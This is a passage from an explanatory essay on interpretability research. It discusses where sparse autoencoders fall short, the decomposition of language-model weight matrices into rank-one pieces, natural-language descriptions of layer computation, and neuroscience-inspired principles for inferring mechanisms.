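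After these and other results, the team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority. They still found SAEs useful for exploring data. For example, they noticed from a feature for question marks that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have relied on punctuation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found such accidental patterns with simpler methods too. Plain classifiers aren't always robust either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied whether a model can tell that a question is answerable, and found that the accuracy of plain classifiers on new datasets varied strongly with small differences in the training data.

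When a surrogate behaves differently on new inputs, the cause may be in the network rather than the surrogate. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model and its SAEs on stories without typos, then gave the model stories with typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active in one of the later layers. They interpret this as the model inferring concepts unrelated to the text. But the SAE might need more features because it describes unfamiliar vectors badly. The same ambiguity applies to Vystrčilová and colleagues' retinal filters, which changed between noise and film.

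Some of the trouble may come from how SAEs compute their features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested them on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, the training data contained concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. SAEs failed on the missing pair even when they were given the correct concept values during training. Sparse coding succeeded. Like Olshausen and Field's method, it searches for the best coefficients for each input. If this holds in real models, computing the features in a better way could help even with the same dictionary.

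### Taking the weights apart

Another approach is to stop fitting a simpler network and divide up the original one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. A remainder term makes the sum of the pieces exact. The network keeps its nonlinearities and its sequence of layers, so the pieces are parts of the original computation.

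Training also requires that few pieces matter on any given token. A separate network estimates which ones matter, and removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, must not change the output much. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result by 5, so the method has to count both as necessary. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some chosen at random and others chosen by an optimizer to change the output as much as possible.

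In Lange and colleagues' toy network, this approach should rule out the shortcut. The second-layer neuron's weights have to appear somewhere in the sum, and removing them changes the answer whenever the answer is true. A lookup table in the first layer could not replace them.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered on any token. The last layer had the most, at 92. The method also covers attention, which transcoders leave out, and the researchers found pieces with recognizable roles that were spread over several attention heads. They used what they learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

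However, the decomposition performed noticeably worse than the original model. With all the pieces present, it performed as well as the original model had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces that mattered on each token, this fell to about 12%. These percentages exaggerate the drop, because language models improve slowly late in training. The prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94.

The comparison with transcoders also depends on the training objectives. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, their method increased the prediction loss less than per-layer transcoders or CLTs did at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting sparsity. But they had trained their method to preserve the model's final output, and the transcoders to reproduce each MLP's activations. The clear lead disappeared when they trained and evaluated all the methods on the same range of objectives,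 although their method held up better when the training objective differed from the one used for scoring.

The evidence for faithfulness is also limited. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved when an optimizer chose which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. On a scale where 0 means no change, the result was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization and 25.3 after 160, so removing some combinations of these pieces changes the model's predictions a great deal. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but it is unclear how much robustness is enough. The model also has only four layers, so it is a poor test of whether the method can handle long chains of computation.

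A very different proposal is to describe a stack of layers in words. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao trained one language model to write a short explanation of how a 24-layer model had changed a token's vector, and another to reconstruct the change from the explanation alone. Training raised the variance explained by the reconstructions from 12% to 50%. But of the 100 explanations Hao checked, only 20 both made a plausible prediction about the next token and correctly stated which tokens the model had promoted or suppressed. These are early results from a small model, but here too the fit improved much more than the quality of the explanations would suggest.

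### Rules for inferring a mechanism

Even with better tools, researchers would still have to decide what a result proves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation built from a CLT is first of all an explanation of the CLT. It compares this with biologists' use of model organisms, where a finding in mice is only a hypothesis about humans until someone tests it in humans. Similarly, an attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the language model until researchers test it by intervening on the model itself.

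Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further and propose explicit rules for moving from observations to claims about mechanisms. They argue that neuroscientists spent decades learning to separate questions that interpretability researchers now tend to treat as one. They start from the premise that every conclusion depends on how someone measured the system. In the licence example, for instance, two surrogates for the same model suggested different mechanisms.

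They then list five further principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read out information about a task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it.
2. Separate information that is present from information that the system uses. Many parts of the human visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people categorize the object.
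3. Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden change had also disturbed other circuits.
4. Work out how the parts depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and be willing to change the original choice of what to study.

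These rules are sensible but general. They don't specify how much evidence is enough, and a researcher could follow them and still choose an uninformative intervention. The fourth rule is the most useful for the problem of skipped steps, because its neuroscience example is an experiment that interpretability researchers can copy.

Neuroscientists studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each half might have maintained this activity alone, or each might have depended on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each half could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

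Lange and colleagues propose a similar test for two layers of a language model: hide the first layer's output from the second. This should do little harm if both layers merely strengthen the same feature, but it should break the behaviour if the second layer needs that output to compute something new. In the toy network, hiding e and h from the second-layer neuron changes i from 1 to 0, so the network must be using two steps, even though the CLT reproduced every output with one.
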